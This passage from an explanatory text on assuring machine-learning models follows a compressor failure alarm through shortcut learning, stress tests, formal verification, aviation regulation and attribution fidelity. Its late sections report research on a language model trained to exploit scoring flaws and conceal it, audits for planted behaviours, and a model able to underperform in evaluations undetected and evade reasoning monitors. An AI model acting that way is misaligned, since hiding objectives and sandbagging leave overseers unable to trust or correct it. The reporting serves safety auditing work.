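where β is the infection rate and γ the recovery rate. Case counts from this period determine the difference β − γ but say little about either rate separately. For example, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day give the same early curve as β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. Yet the standard epidemic equations predict that about 94% of the population will eventually catch the disease in the first case and 68% in the second. A forecaster who chose between the two by their fit to the early counts would be guessing.

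Neural networks have far more parameters than this, and the researchers found the same problem in practice. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Networks that graded diabetic eye disease also had similar test scores, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

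In another experiment, the team trained networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Networks with similar scores reacted differently when the researchers shifted the time of day in the records or changed which laboratory tests they included. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect how a hospital works, which may differ at another hospital.

The compressor's engineers can check for underspecification with little effort. They train ten networks from different random starting parameters and compare their outputs on recent sensor data, which needs no labels. Suppose all ten catch between 188 and 192 of the 200 failure hours but disagree about one in five cold starts. The training records evidently did not determine the right answer for cold starts, so the network with the highest score is not necessarily right about them. The engineers need more cold-start data or a rule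 that keeps the alarm from relying on the network during cold starts.

This check finds only disagreement. If the records contain an easy shortcut, all ten networks may use it and agree on the wrong answer.

### The logging-rate shortcut

The compressor's sensors normally store one reading a minute, but technicians raised the rate to one reading a second when they suspected a bearing was faulty. The logging rate is one of the network's 40 channels. A high rate therefore predicts failure in the training data, and predicts it equally well in the test data, which came from the same machines and technicians.

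A network that relied on the rate would score well by repeating suspicions the technicians already had. Once the plant used the alarm, technicians might wait for it instead of making their own checks. Nobody would then raise the rate, and the network would lose the signal that had produced its good score.

Deleting the channel might not remove the shortcut. Suppose another channel stores the highest vibration reading in each hour. The highest of 3,600 readings tends to exceed the highest of 60, even on a healthy machine. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average at the high rate, compared with 2.3 at the normal rate. The network could still infer from this channel what the technicians suspected.

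Several medical research teams produced a similar fault early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They reported neural networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with almost perfect scores. But they had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections also distinguished the two groups of patients.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data of this kind. The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Explanation methods and deliberate changes to the images suggested that the networks were using features such as the position of the shoulders and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

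### Tests from other sites

Testing at another site can reveal a shortcut if the habit that created it doesn't exist there. A plant that logs every sensor at one fixed rate would be a good place to test the compressor network, because the shortcut would still work at a plant whose technicians raise the rate when they suspect a bearing fault. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts work at several hospitals, so a good score on outside data doesn't prove that a network detects disease.

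A low score at the second plant is also hard to interpret. Its compressors may use a different bearing or lie outside the operating domain, so the network could fail there and still work well at the first plant. Before the test, engineers should write down how the plants differ and which of those differences the network ought to tolerate.

Failures at the second plant are as rare as at the first. If the plant can supply only ten failure hours and the network catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still about 26%. This test can expose a shortcut that ruins performance, but it cannot show that the network meets a strict limit on misses. The engineers could get more examples by running bearings to failure on a test rig, but they would have to show that wear on the rig resembles wear in the plant.

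### Stress tests by condition

Engineers can also divide the existing results by operating condition. Suppose technicians had suspected a fault and raised the logging rate in 150 of the 200 failure hours. The network caught 148 of those, but only 42 of the 50 hours at the normal rate. It therefore caught 95% of the failure hours overall but missed 16% of those in which nobody had suspected a fault, when the alarm would have been most useful.

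The gap could exist even if the network did not use the rate, because technicians may have suspected the bearings with the most obvious wear, which any model would detect more easily. To separate these explanations, the engineers need to change the logging rate without changing the wear. They take the 150 hours that have a reading every second, keep one reading in 60, recalculate the channels and reset the recorded rate to normal. Then they run the network again.

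Suppose the network now catches 110 of those 150 hours instead of 148. The same bearings were wearing in the same way, so the rate must have accounted for the other 38 catches. Together with the 42 catches at the normal rate, the network would have caught 152 of 200, or 76%. This figure estimates how the alarm would perform after technicians stopped raising the rate much better than the 95% figure does.

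The method works for any condition that engineers can simulate realistically by editing recorded data, such as added sensor noise, a missing channel or the temperature error of a worn sensor. Engineers cannot reliably calculate from summer recordings what every sensor would have shown in winter, because the oil, the gas and the load would all have changed together.

The method also depends on someone thinking to test the logging rate. A technician who remembers why the rate changed may be more useful than another thousand hours of testing. The safety engineer should ask the people who produced the records what they did when they suspected a fault, then test whether each habit they describe affects the model's output.

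Dividing the data also leaves few failures in each group. If engineers sort 200 failure hours equally into 20 conditions, each contains ten, too few to rule out a miss rate of 26%. If they examine enough small groups, some will look bad by chance, so they should choose the main conditions before seeing the results and confirm any surprise on new data.

### How a solver proves a property

*Formal verification* uses a program called a solver to analyse the network's arithmetic. The solver either proves, without sampling, that a stated property holds for every input in a range or finds an input that breaks it.

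Many networks are built from units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Consider a network with one input, the vibration *v*, and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, v − 7)

h₂ = max(0, v − 9)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network recommends a shutdown if *s* is above zero. An engineer wants to prove that it does so for every vibration between 8 and 15 millimetres per second, so the solver searches that range for a value that makes *s* zero or less.

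The solver begins with rough bounds. Over this range h₁ lies between 1 and 8, and h₂ between 0 and 6, so *s* must lie between −5 and 8. These bounds don't settle whether *s* is always positive, because they ignore that both units depend on the same vibration. The solver therefore splits the range at 9, where h₂ switches on. Below 9, h₂ is zero and *s* equals v − 7, which lies between 1 and 2. From 9 upwards, both units are on and *s* equals (v − 7) − (v − 9), which is always 2. Since *s* is positive in both parts, the property holds for every vibration in the range, including those nobody has tested.

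A larger network requires more splits. If the compressor network's 128 inner units are of this type, they have 2¹²⁸ possible on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A practical solver cannot try them all, so it uses bounds to show that most units stay either on or off throughout the range, and splits only on the rest.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early solver of this kind and tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network had 300 inner units and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Its output was either no conflict or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

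One property was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* says Reluplex proved ten such properties, but in the original results the solver proved many cases, found violating inputs in others and ran out of time on some. Each violating input gave engineers a specific situation to examine.

### What solvers can handle

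Since 2020, researchers have compared solvers in a contest called VNN-COMP. Each solver is given a network and a property, and must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The contest now routinely includes the ACAS Xu networks. Leading solvers settle nearly all of those cases within about two minutes each, whereas Reluplex often needed hours.

Contests since 2022 have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a solver has proved, because the properties are narrow. The solver has to prove only that the classifier will not change its answer if someone slightly alters one or more of the 150,528 numbers in a particular image. The proof does not cover other photographs of the same object.

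The compressor network has fewer inner units than an ACAS Xu network, but its 40 inputs make the search harder. Its engineers could write down useful properties, for example that higher vibration never cancels a shutdown recommendation if every other reading stays the same, and that changing only the logging-rate channel never changes the recommendation. If the network relies on that channel, the solver can return two sets of readings that differ only in the logging rate but lead to different recommendations.

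The plant most needs the network to recommend a shutdown whenever a bearing is about to fail. A solver cannot check that it does, because nobody can define "about to fail" in terms of the 40 readings. If the engineers could, they would program that definition directly and not need the network. Carmakers have the same difficulty verifying pedestrian detection, because no one can specify which combinations of pixels show a person.

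ACAS Xu avoids part of this problem because engineers can state what the network should do in terms of distances, speeds and angles. But a proof that the network gives the right advice at one moment does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. That also depends on the pilots or autopilots, the sensors and the advice that follows.

A proof also applies only to the network the solver analysed. Solvers often treat numbers as exact, while the computer in the plant rounds them. Engineers may also compress a network to fit on a small processor, and then they need evidence that the compressed version behaves like the original.

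### EASA's learning assurance

Because no single remedy is enough, aviation regulators want a sequence of checks on how developers made the model. EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to unseen data, and remain robust in foreseeable conditions.

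In conventional development, engineers follow a V-shaped process, working down from the requirements to the code and then up through tests of ever larger parts of the system. EASA extends this to a W by adding a second V for the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must define data requirements, check that the records are complete and correctly labelled, and document how they produced each version of the model. They must also train the model, test it on independent data and show that transferring it to the operational computer has not degraded its behaviour.

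Under learning assurance, the compressor's engineers would first describe the operating domain in enough detail to check their records against it. If they included the normal logging rate, a reviewer would notice that 150 of the 200 failure hours were logged at a different rate. If they listed only pressures, temperatures and speeds, the review could miss the shortcut. The process can help reviewers find such faults, but this depends on which conditions the engineers include in the description.

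EASA also wants a measurable bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data, which it lists as Objective LM-04. One simple bound from statistics states, with 95% confidence, that

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10 misses in 200 independent hours, the formula gives 5% + 8.7%, or 13.7%. This is more cautious than the interval calculated earlier, which ended at 9.0%. Other bounds can also use the training data, but they add a penalty for the model's flexibility. For large networks, the classical versions can give an upper limit above 100%, which is uninformative. All these bounds assume that new data resemble the old, so the plant could not have used them to detect the change in technicians' habits.

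EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as having too few cold starts in the training data, and developers can reduce it by collecting more data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, including sensor noise and inconsistent labels. Some of it will remain however much data the plant records, so the safety assessment has to allow for it.

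The agency accepts that these measures may not fully explain how a model works, and it expects additional safeguards for the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance if people cannot understand or trace their decisions. Taken literally, this rule would exclude aviation equivalents of the compressor network even if they had excellent test records and several proven properties.

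### The criticality levels EASA first excluded

Aviation engineers assign each hardware or software item a development assurance level according to how serious its failure could be. Level A is the most demanding. The rules for large aeroplanes also limit how often failures of each severity may occur. Engineers can use the formula 3/n to calculate how many hours of failure-free operation they would need to demonstrate each limit by testing alone.

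| Worst effect of failure | Assurance level | Permitted rate per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (about 3,400 years) |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (about 34 years) |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (about four months) |

In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only in items below levels A and B. It also excluded the two highest software levels for air traffic systems, SWAL 1 and 2, and levels AL 1 to 3 on a related scale. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, it would accept only level D and its equivalents, SWAL 4 and AL 5. Developers cannot avoid these limits by dividing a machine-learning component into parts and giving some of them a lower level.

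EASA explained that the industry had little operating experience with the agency's guidance and lacked accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. The figures in the table suggest how large the gap is, since a fleet or a simulator can accumulate 300,000 hours but no test programme will reach 3 billion. Engineers who want to use a network at level A need a strong argument based on something other than failure-free hours.

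The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins, so the paper is partly the company's account of its own success.

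The network in this example is also easier to verify than the compressor alarm, because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm that engineers can presumably run to get the right answer for any number of test cases. The compressor's engineers have no such algorithm, so they must wait for bearings to fail.

### The aviation standards in October 2026

EASA has largely kept its restrictions as it turns the guidance into rules. NPA 2025-07, the specifications it proposed in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, covers automation Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to keep training and test data independent and show that their data represent the operating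 domain.

The proposal is not yet law. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward these more specific requirements.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 automation. EASA did not mention relaxing the criticality limits in its announcement of the draft. Covering more techniques would not by itself allow developers to use them in the most critical functions.

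Industry bodies are writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 its committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and some of the supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

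The draft the committee presented in 2025 covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. For aircraft, it went no higher than level C, in line with EASA's guidance, but for air traffic systems it allowed SWAL 2 and AL 3, which EASA had excluded. Unless the two bodies resolve this difference, a developer could follow the standard for an air traffic system at one of those levels and still have EASA reject it.

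Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

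For the compressor alarm, a safety engineer following the FAA's approach would examine the network's performance at the normal logging rate, where it caught 42 of 50 failure hours. Under EASA's approach, the engineer would examine why three-quarters of the failure hours came from machines that technicians already suspected. The engineer needs both kinds of evidence, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and flawed records can make its test score misleadingly good.

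## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The test results leave the safety engineer uneasy about the compressor alarm, so the engineer asks why the network recommended particular shutdowns. A feature attribution method attributes the recommendations mostly to vibration at the bearing that later failed. The bearing specialist would have looked at the same reading, so the engineer approves the alarm. If the network was relying on the logging rate instead, the explanation did harm, because without it the engineer might have insisted on more tests.

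The specialist's approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. He compared it with what he knows about bearings, so he would have approved the same scores whatever the network computed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes plausibility from fidelity (which it calls faithfulness) and argues that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation.

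Industrial studies often check only whether an explanation is plausible. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) applied several attribution methods to models that inspect castings, locate defects on metal surfaces and detect faulty machines by their sound. It judged the explanations by whether they made physical sense and did not try to develop quantitative measures. An earlier review of 35 papers on machine health, *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Mohd Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021), found that almost none measured the quality of their explanations.

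### How Shapley values divide an output

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs using the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs are the team members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's actual output and its output for a reference case.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs. For any subset *S*, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others have reference values. The Shapley value of input *i* is

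φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is the change in output when input *i* joins the subset. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change that the input makes, over every order in which someone could add the inputs.

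Suppose the compressor network had only two inputs and gave these failure probabilities:

| Inputs at their alarm values | Predicted probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Vibration only | 52% |
| Oil temperature only | 12% |
| Both | 92% |

With two inputs there are two orders, so each change has a weight of one half:

φ(vibration) = ½ (52 − 2) + ½ (92 − 12) = 65 points

φ(oil) = ½ (12 − 2) + ½ (92 − 52) = 25 points

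The scores add up to 90 points, the full difference between 2% and 92%. Shapley values always have this property. With 40 channels there are about 1.1 trillion subsets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample or exploit the structure of the model.

Even exact scores are easy to misread. If vibration returned to normal, the probability would fall by 80 points, from 92% to 12%, but an operator might take vibration's score of 65 to mean a fall of 65 points. The score is lower because high vibration and hot oil together add 30 points beyond their separate effects, and the Shapley rule splits those 30 points equally between them. No pair of scores can give the correct fall for resetting vibration, resetting oil temperature and resetting both, because scores of 80 and 40 would be right for each reading alone but would overstate the effect of resetting both by 30 points.

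### Baselines and correlated inputs

A network needs a number in every channel, so a program that removes an input has to replace it with a reference value, called a baseline. The calculation above took its baseline from a healthy machine with cool oil. If the engineer instead chooses a healthy machine with oil as hot as the faulty machine's was during the alarm, resetting the oil temperature changes nothing. The output is then 12% without high vibration and 92% with it, so vibration scores 80 points and oil scores zero.

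Both calculations use the same network and the same alarm. The first explains the alarm by comparing this machine with a cool healthy one, and the second by comparing it with a hot healthy one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an operator who sees only the scores cannot tell which one was used.

Another common method, integrated gradients, follows a straight path from the baseline *b* to the actual input *x* and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

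φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Because of the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, any reading equal to its baseline scores zero, however strongly the model responds to it.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose two sensors, A and B, sit on the same bearing and always agree, but the network uses only A. One version of SHAP resets each channel independently and gives A all 90 points and B none. Another version fills in missing readings from past hours that match the known ones. If B is known to be high, A was also high in every matching hour, so knowing either reading is enough to bring the output to 92%. This version gives each sensor 45 points, although B has no effect on the network's output.

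The first version describes the network's arithmetic better. However, it requires running the network on combinations of inputs that no real machine produces, such as high vibration at A and normal vibration at B, and training did little to determine the outputs for those combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks anyone who uses this version on correlated inputs to declare this problem and the ambiguity about what a missing input means.

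### Randomizing the weights

If a method explains what a network has learned, its explanations should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. They replaced a trained network's weights, its main parameters, with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

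Maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers randomized layers of the network. A developer looking for a fault in a network could not learn anything about its weights from such maps. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel changes the output. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals.

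In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network's accuracy on new images was no better than chance, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a model nor training data.

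*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, so failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, because one that calculated the right scores but assigned them to the wrong inputs would still pass.

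The test is still worth running because it takes so little time. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that randomizes ten layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after. The compressor's engineers could do the same in an afternoon. If vibration still ranked first with random weights, the ranking would probably reflect the size of the vibration readings rather than anything the network had learned.

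### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Passing the weight test doesn't show that a method can expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether explanation methods could find them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the marked class. They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

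Feature attribution highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and gave the methods images containing it. The methods did poorly on blur, which has no clear outline. They also highlighted the tag for normal networks that did not rely on it, so a user could have rejected a sound network.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may have no reason to examine images that contain one. The researchers therefore compared maps from faulty and normal networks on unmarked images, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For hand X-rays, three attribution methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, and guided backpropagation scored 0.75. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag. On their own scale, however, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the first three methods did produce different maps. But the difference doesn't identify the tag, and an engineer rarely has a normal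 network to compare against.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw only the predictions of a faulty network gave it a median of 4. The median was 3, the middle of the scale, among people who saw any of three kinds of explanation but had not been warned about shortcuts. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user supplies, so the user must already have thought of the shortcut.

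*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how well explanations distinguish networks with an unknown shortcut from networks without it. Its results are more encouraging and suggest that some methods do provide useful information. This test also requires networks of both kinds.

Later experiments varied how strongly a network relied on the planted shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a small patch into a growing share of one class's training images. The proportion of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the patch rose with that share, as it should for a faithful method. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that one method failed a similar test. The method should have given less weight to real facial features as the classifier came to depend on the shortcut. Instead, those weights rose sharply when every training image contained the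 shortcut, even though the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that earlier reports of success lacked. Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a translucent watermark, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each group carried the watermark, so it was uninformative. In the third, no training picture had one. Networks from the first condition had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which confirms that they had used the watermark.

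Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three conditions. Whether a test picture contained a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its score, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. When the researchers reversed the colour scale so that dark pixels had the larger numbers, some methods gave the watermark less importance, although the pictures looked the same.

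Responding to an uninformative watermark may help a network, for instance by letting it subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, so a high score in the second condition may be accurate. But the watermark tended to score highest in networks trained without watermarks, which had no such use for it. The experiment covered image networks and five methods with default settings, and Adebayo and Muelly's team warned that the results might not carry over to time series. A bearing alarm has no equivalent of a bright edge, but a channel with unusually large numbers might get high scores in the same way.

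Instead of inspecting explanations one at a time, a reviewer can look for groups among them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which clusters the explanations of many outputs to find separate strategies within a model. For the compressor's 190 catches, SpRAy might find one large group with high scores for the logging rate and another with high scores for temperature.

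### When measures of fidelity disagree

Clark's five methods agreed about the watermark in networks that had learned nothing about watermarks, so agreement between methods does not prove that they are right. When methods disagree, engineers need a measure of fidelity to choose between them, but different measures also give conflicting results.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three measures of whether an explanation is true to the model. *Sufficiency* keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and measures how far the output falls; a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* removes those inputs instead, so a large fall is good. *Infidelity* changes the inputs in many ways, predicts each change in output from the explanation's scores, and averages the squared errors. The paper proves that any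 two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose the compressor's network raises an alarm if either of two sensors on a bearing shows high vibration, and hot oil makes it slightly more confident. The output is 92% with all three readings, 82% with one or both vibration readings but no hot oil, and 32% with hot oil alone. One explanation names sensor A and another names the oil.

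| Explanation | Fall when only this reading remains | Fall when this reading is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 10 points | 0 points |
| Oil temperature | 60 points | 10 points |

Sensor A scores higher than the oil on sufficiency, because A alone nearly reproduces the alarm, but lower on comprehensiveness, because removing A makes no difference while sensor B is still there.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice must depend on what people will use the explanation for. They examine the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and one bank's proposal to choose those reasons by their average Shapley-based contribution. They find that the purpose of the notices justifies some parts of this procedure but leaves others open. At the plant, an operator who suspects a broken sensor wants to know whether the alarm would clear without that sensor's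 reading, so the suitable measure is comprehensiveness. The engineers should choose the measure before they see any results, because otherwise a supplier could pick whichever one makes its product look best.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Most recent work of this kind concerns language models, networks that generate text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks these activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

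In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which had access to neither the parameters nor the training data, did not. The result shows that access helps, but it gives little evidence of how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had other tools.

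*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools separately on 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining any activations. It used another language model to write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

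Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by themselves, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from realistic conversations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameter names caused most of these errors. When the researchers changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts.

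The team then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, or to either of two tools that describe activations in words, did not improve the model's predictions. Descriptions from one of the verbal tools contained an actual cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The team used a stronger investigator than AuditBench had, and repeated the test with models from two other companies, so a weak investigator probably does not explain the result. But the team allowed only tools that read activations, because an investigator that could change them might have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also says that making such tools useful to automated investigators is an unsolved problem.

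The compressor network has only 128 inner units, so its engineers can record the output of every one. If one unit's output rises and falls with the logging rate, the network contains information about the rate but may not use it. To find out, the engineers have to hold that unit's output constant and see whether the recommendations change.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as *chain of thought*. This produces what looks like an explanation without a separate method, but the steps can omit what determined the answer. Researchers often test the steps by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. The steps are unfaithful if they never mention the hint but removing it changes the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in cases without an added hint.

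OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning steps contain, and these steps are less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that the evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

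Gizmodo quotes Astra's technical documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and notes that OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring fragile in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that repeats calculations internally, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

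A plant might have a language model write a note to accompany each compressor alarm. The note would be even further removed from the network's calculation, because a different model would have written it. Under a useful rule from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a claim is directly verifiable if running the model being explained on a particular input would settle it. An engineer could check "The alarm would clear if vibration fell to 4 millimetres per second" this way, but not "The network is concerned about bearing wear".

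### Planting a fault in the compressor network

Priyadershi and colleagues' rubric ruled out explanation methods by their type of output. The plant's engineers must also check whether the remaining methods give correct results on their own data. Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) suggest in *MQG4AI* that unfaithful explanations be treated as a risk that developers must control at a set checkpoint. A planted fault can serve as the test.

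The engineers add a meaningless yes/no channel to a copy of the training records. They switch it on in 1% of normal hours and in 75% of failure hours, the same share that technicians had logged at the high rate. They train ten networks on these records and ten control networks on records where the channel is on in a random 1% of all hours. The planted channel should have a different name and position in each network, since a reviewer who has spotted it once will look for it again.

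Next, they check that the fault took effect by switching the channel off in the failure hours and counting how many catches each network loses. A network that loses none isn't relying on the channel, so an explanation method would be right to ignore the channel for that network.

A colleague who knows nothing about the planted channels then receives explanations from all 20 networks in random order and decides which networks to reject. Suppose the colleague rejects nine of the ten faulty networks, naming the right channel each time, and one of the ten controls. This result is encouraging, but with only ten faulty networks, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If the colleague rejects eight controls instead of one, the method probably highlights any odd-looking channel, as Clark's methods did with the watermark.

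The engineers now apply the method to the real network. Suppose it gives the logging rate one of the three highest scores. They reset that channel to the normal rate in the 150 failure hours that technicians had logged every second, and change nothing else. Catches fall from 148 to 130. Resetting several low-scoring channels in turn makes almost no difference, so the scores correctly predicted which changes matter. Thinning the readings had cut catches further, to 110, so those 20 additional catches must depend on traces of the logging rate in other channels.

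Finally, they repeat the attribution on ten networks trained from different random starting parameters. If the logging rate scores highly in all ten, the records are the cause and retraining won't help. If it scores highly in only four, the explanation is specific to each network, and the plant will have to repeat the test whenever it retrains.

### When the logging rate is not an input

The engineers delete the logging-rate channel and retrain the model. Attribution can't identify the logging rate now, because it only scores the 39 remaining channels. Peak vibration gets the highest score. The bearing specialist finds this entirely reasonable, but peak vibration tends to be higher when there are more readings in the hour.

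The explanation is also true to the model. If the engineers reset peak vibration, many alarms disappear, as the scores predict. The method could pass the weight test and the planted-channel test, and the engineers could still believe that the network detects wear, because they are wrong about what the channel measures. No fidelity test checks their understanding of the channel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray although people cannot see which features reveal it.

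The engineers can look for such causes in information the network never received, including the number of raw readings per hour, the technician on duty and the model of each sensor. They check whether any of these predicts failure by itself. If 0.1% of all hours preceded a failure, and technicians used the high rate in 75% of those hours and 1% of the others, then about 7% of the hours logged at the high rate preceded a failure. A gap that large is a reason to thin the readings and run the network again.

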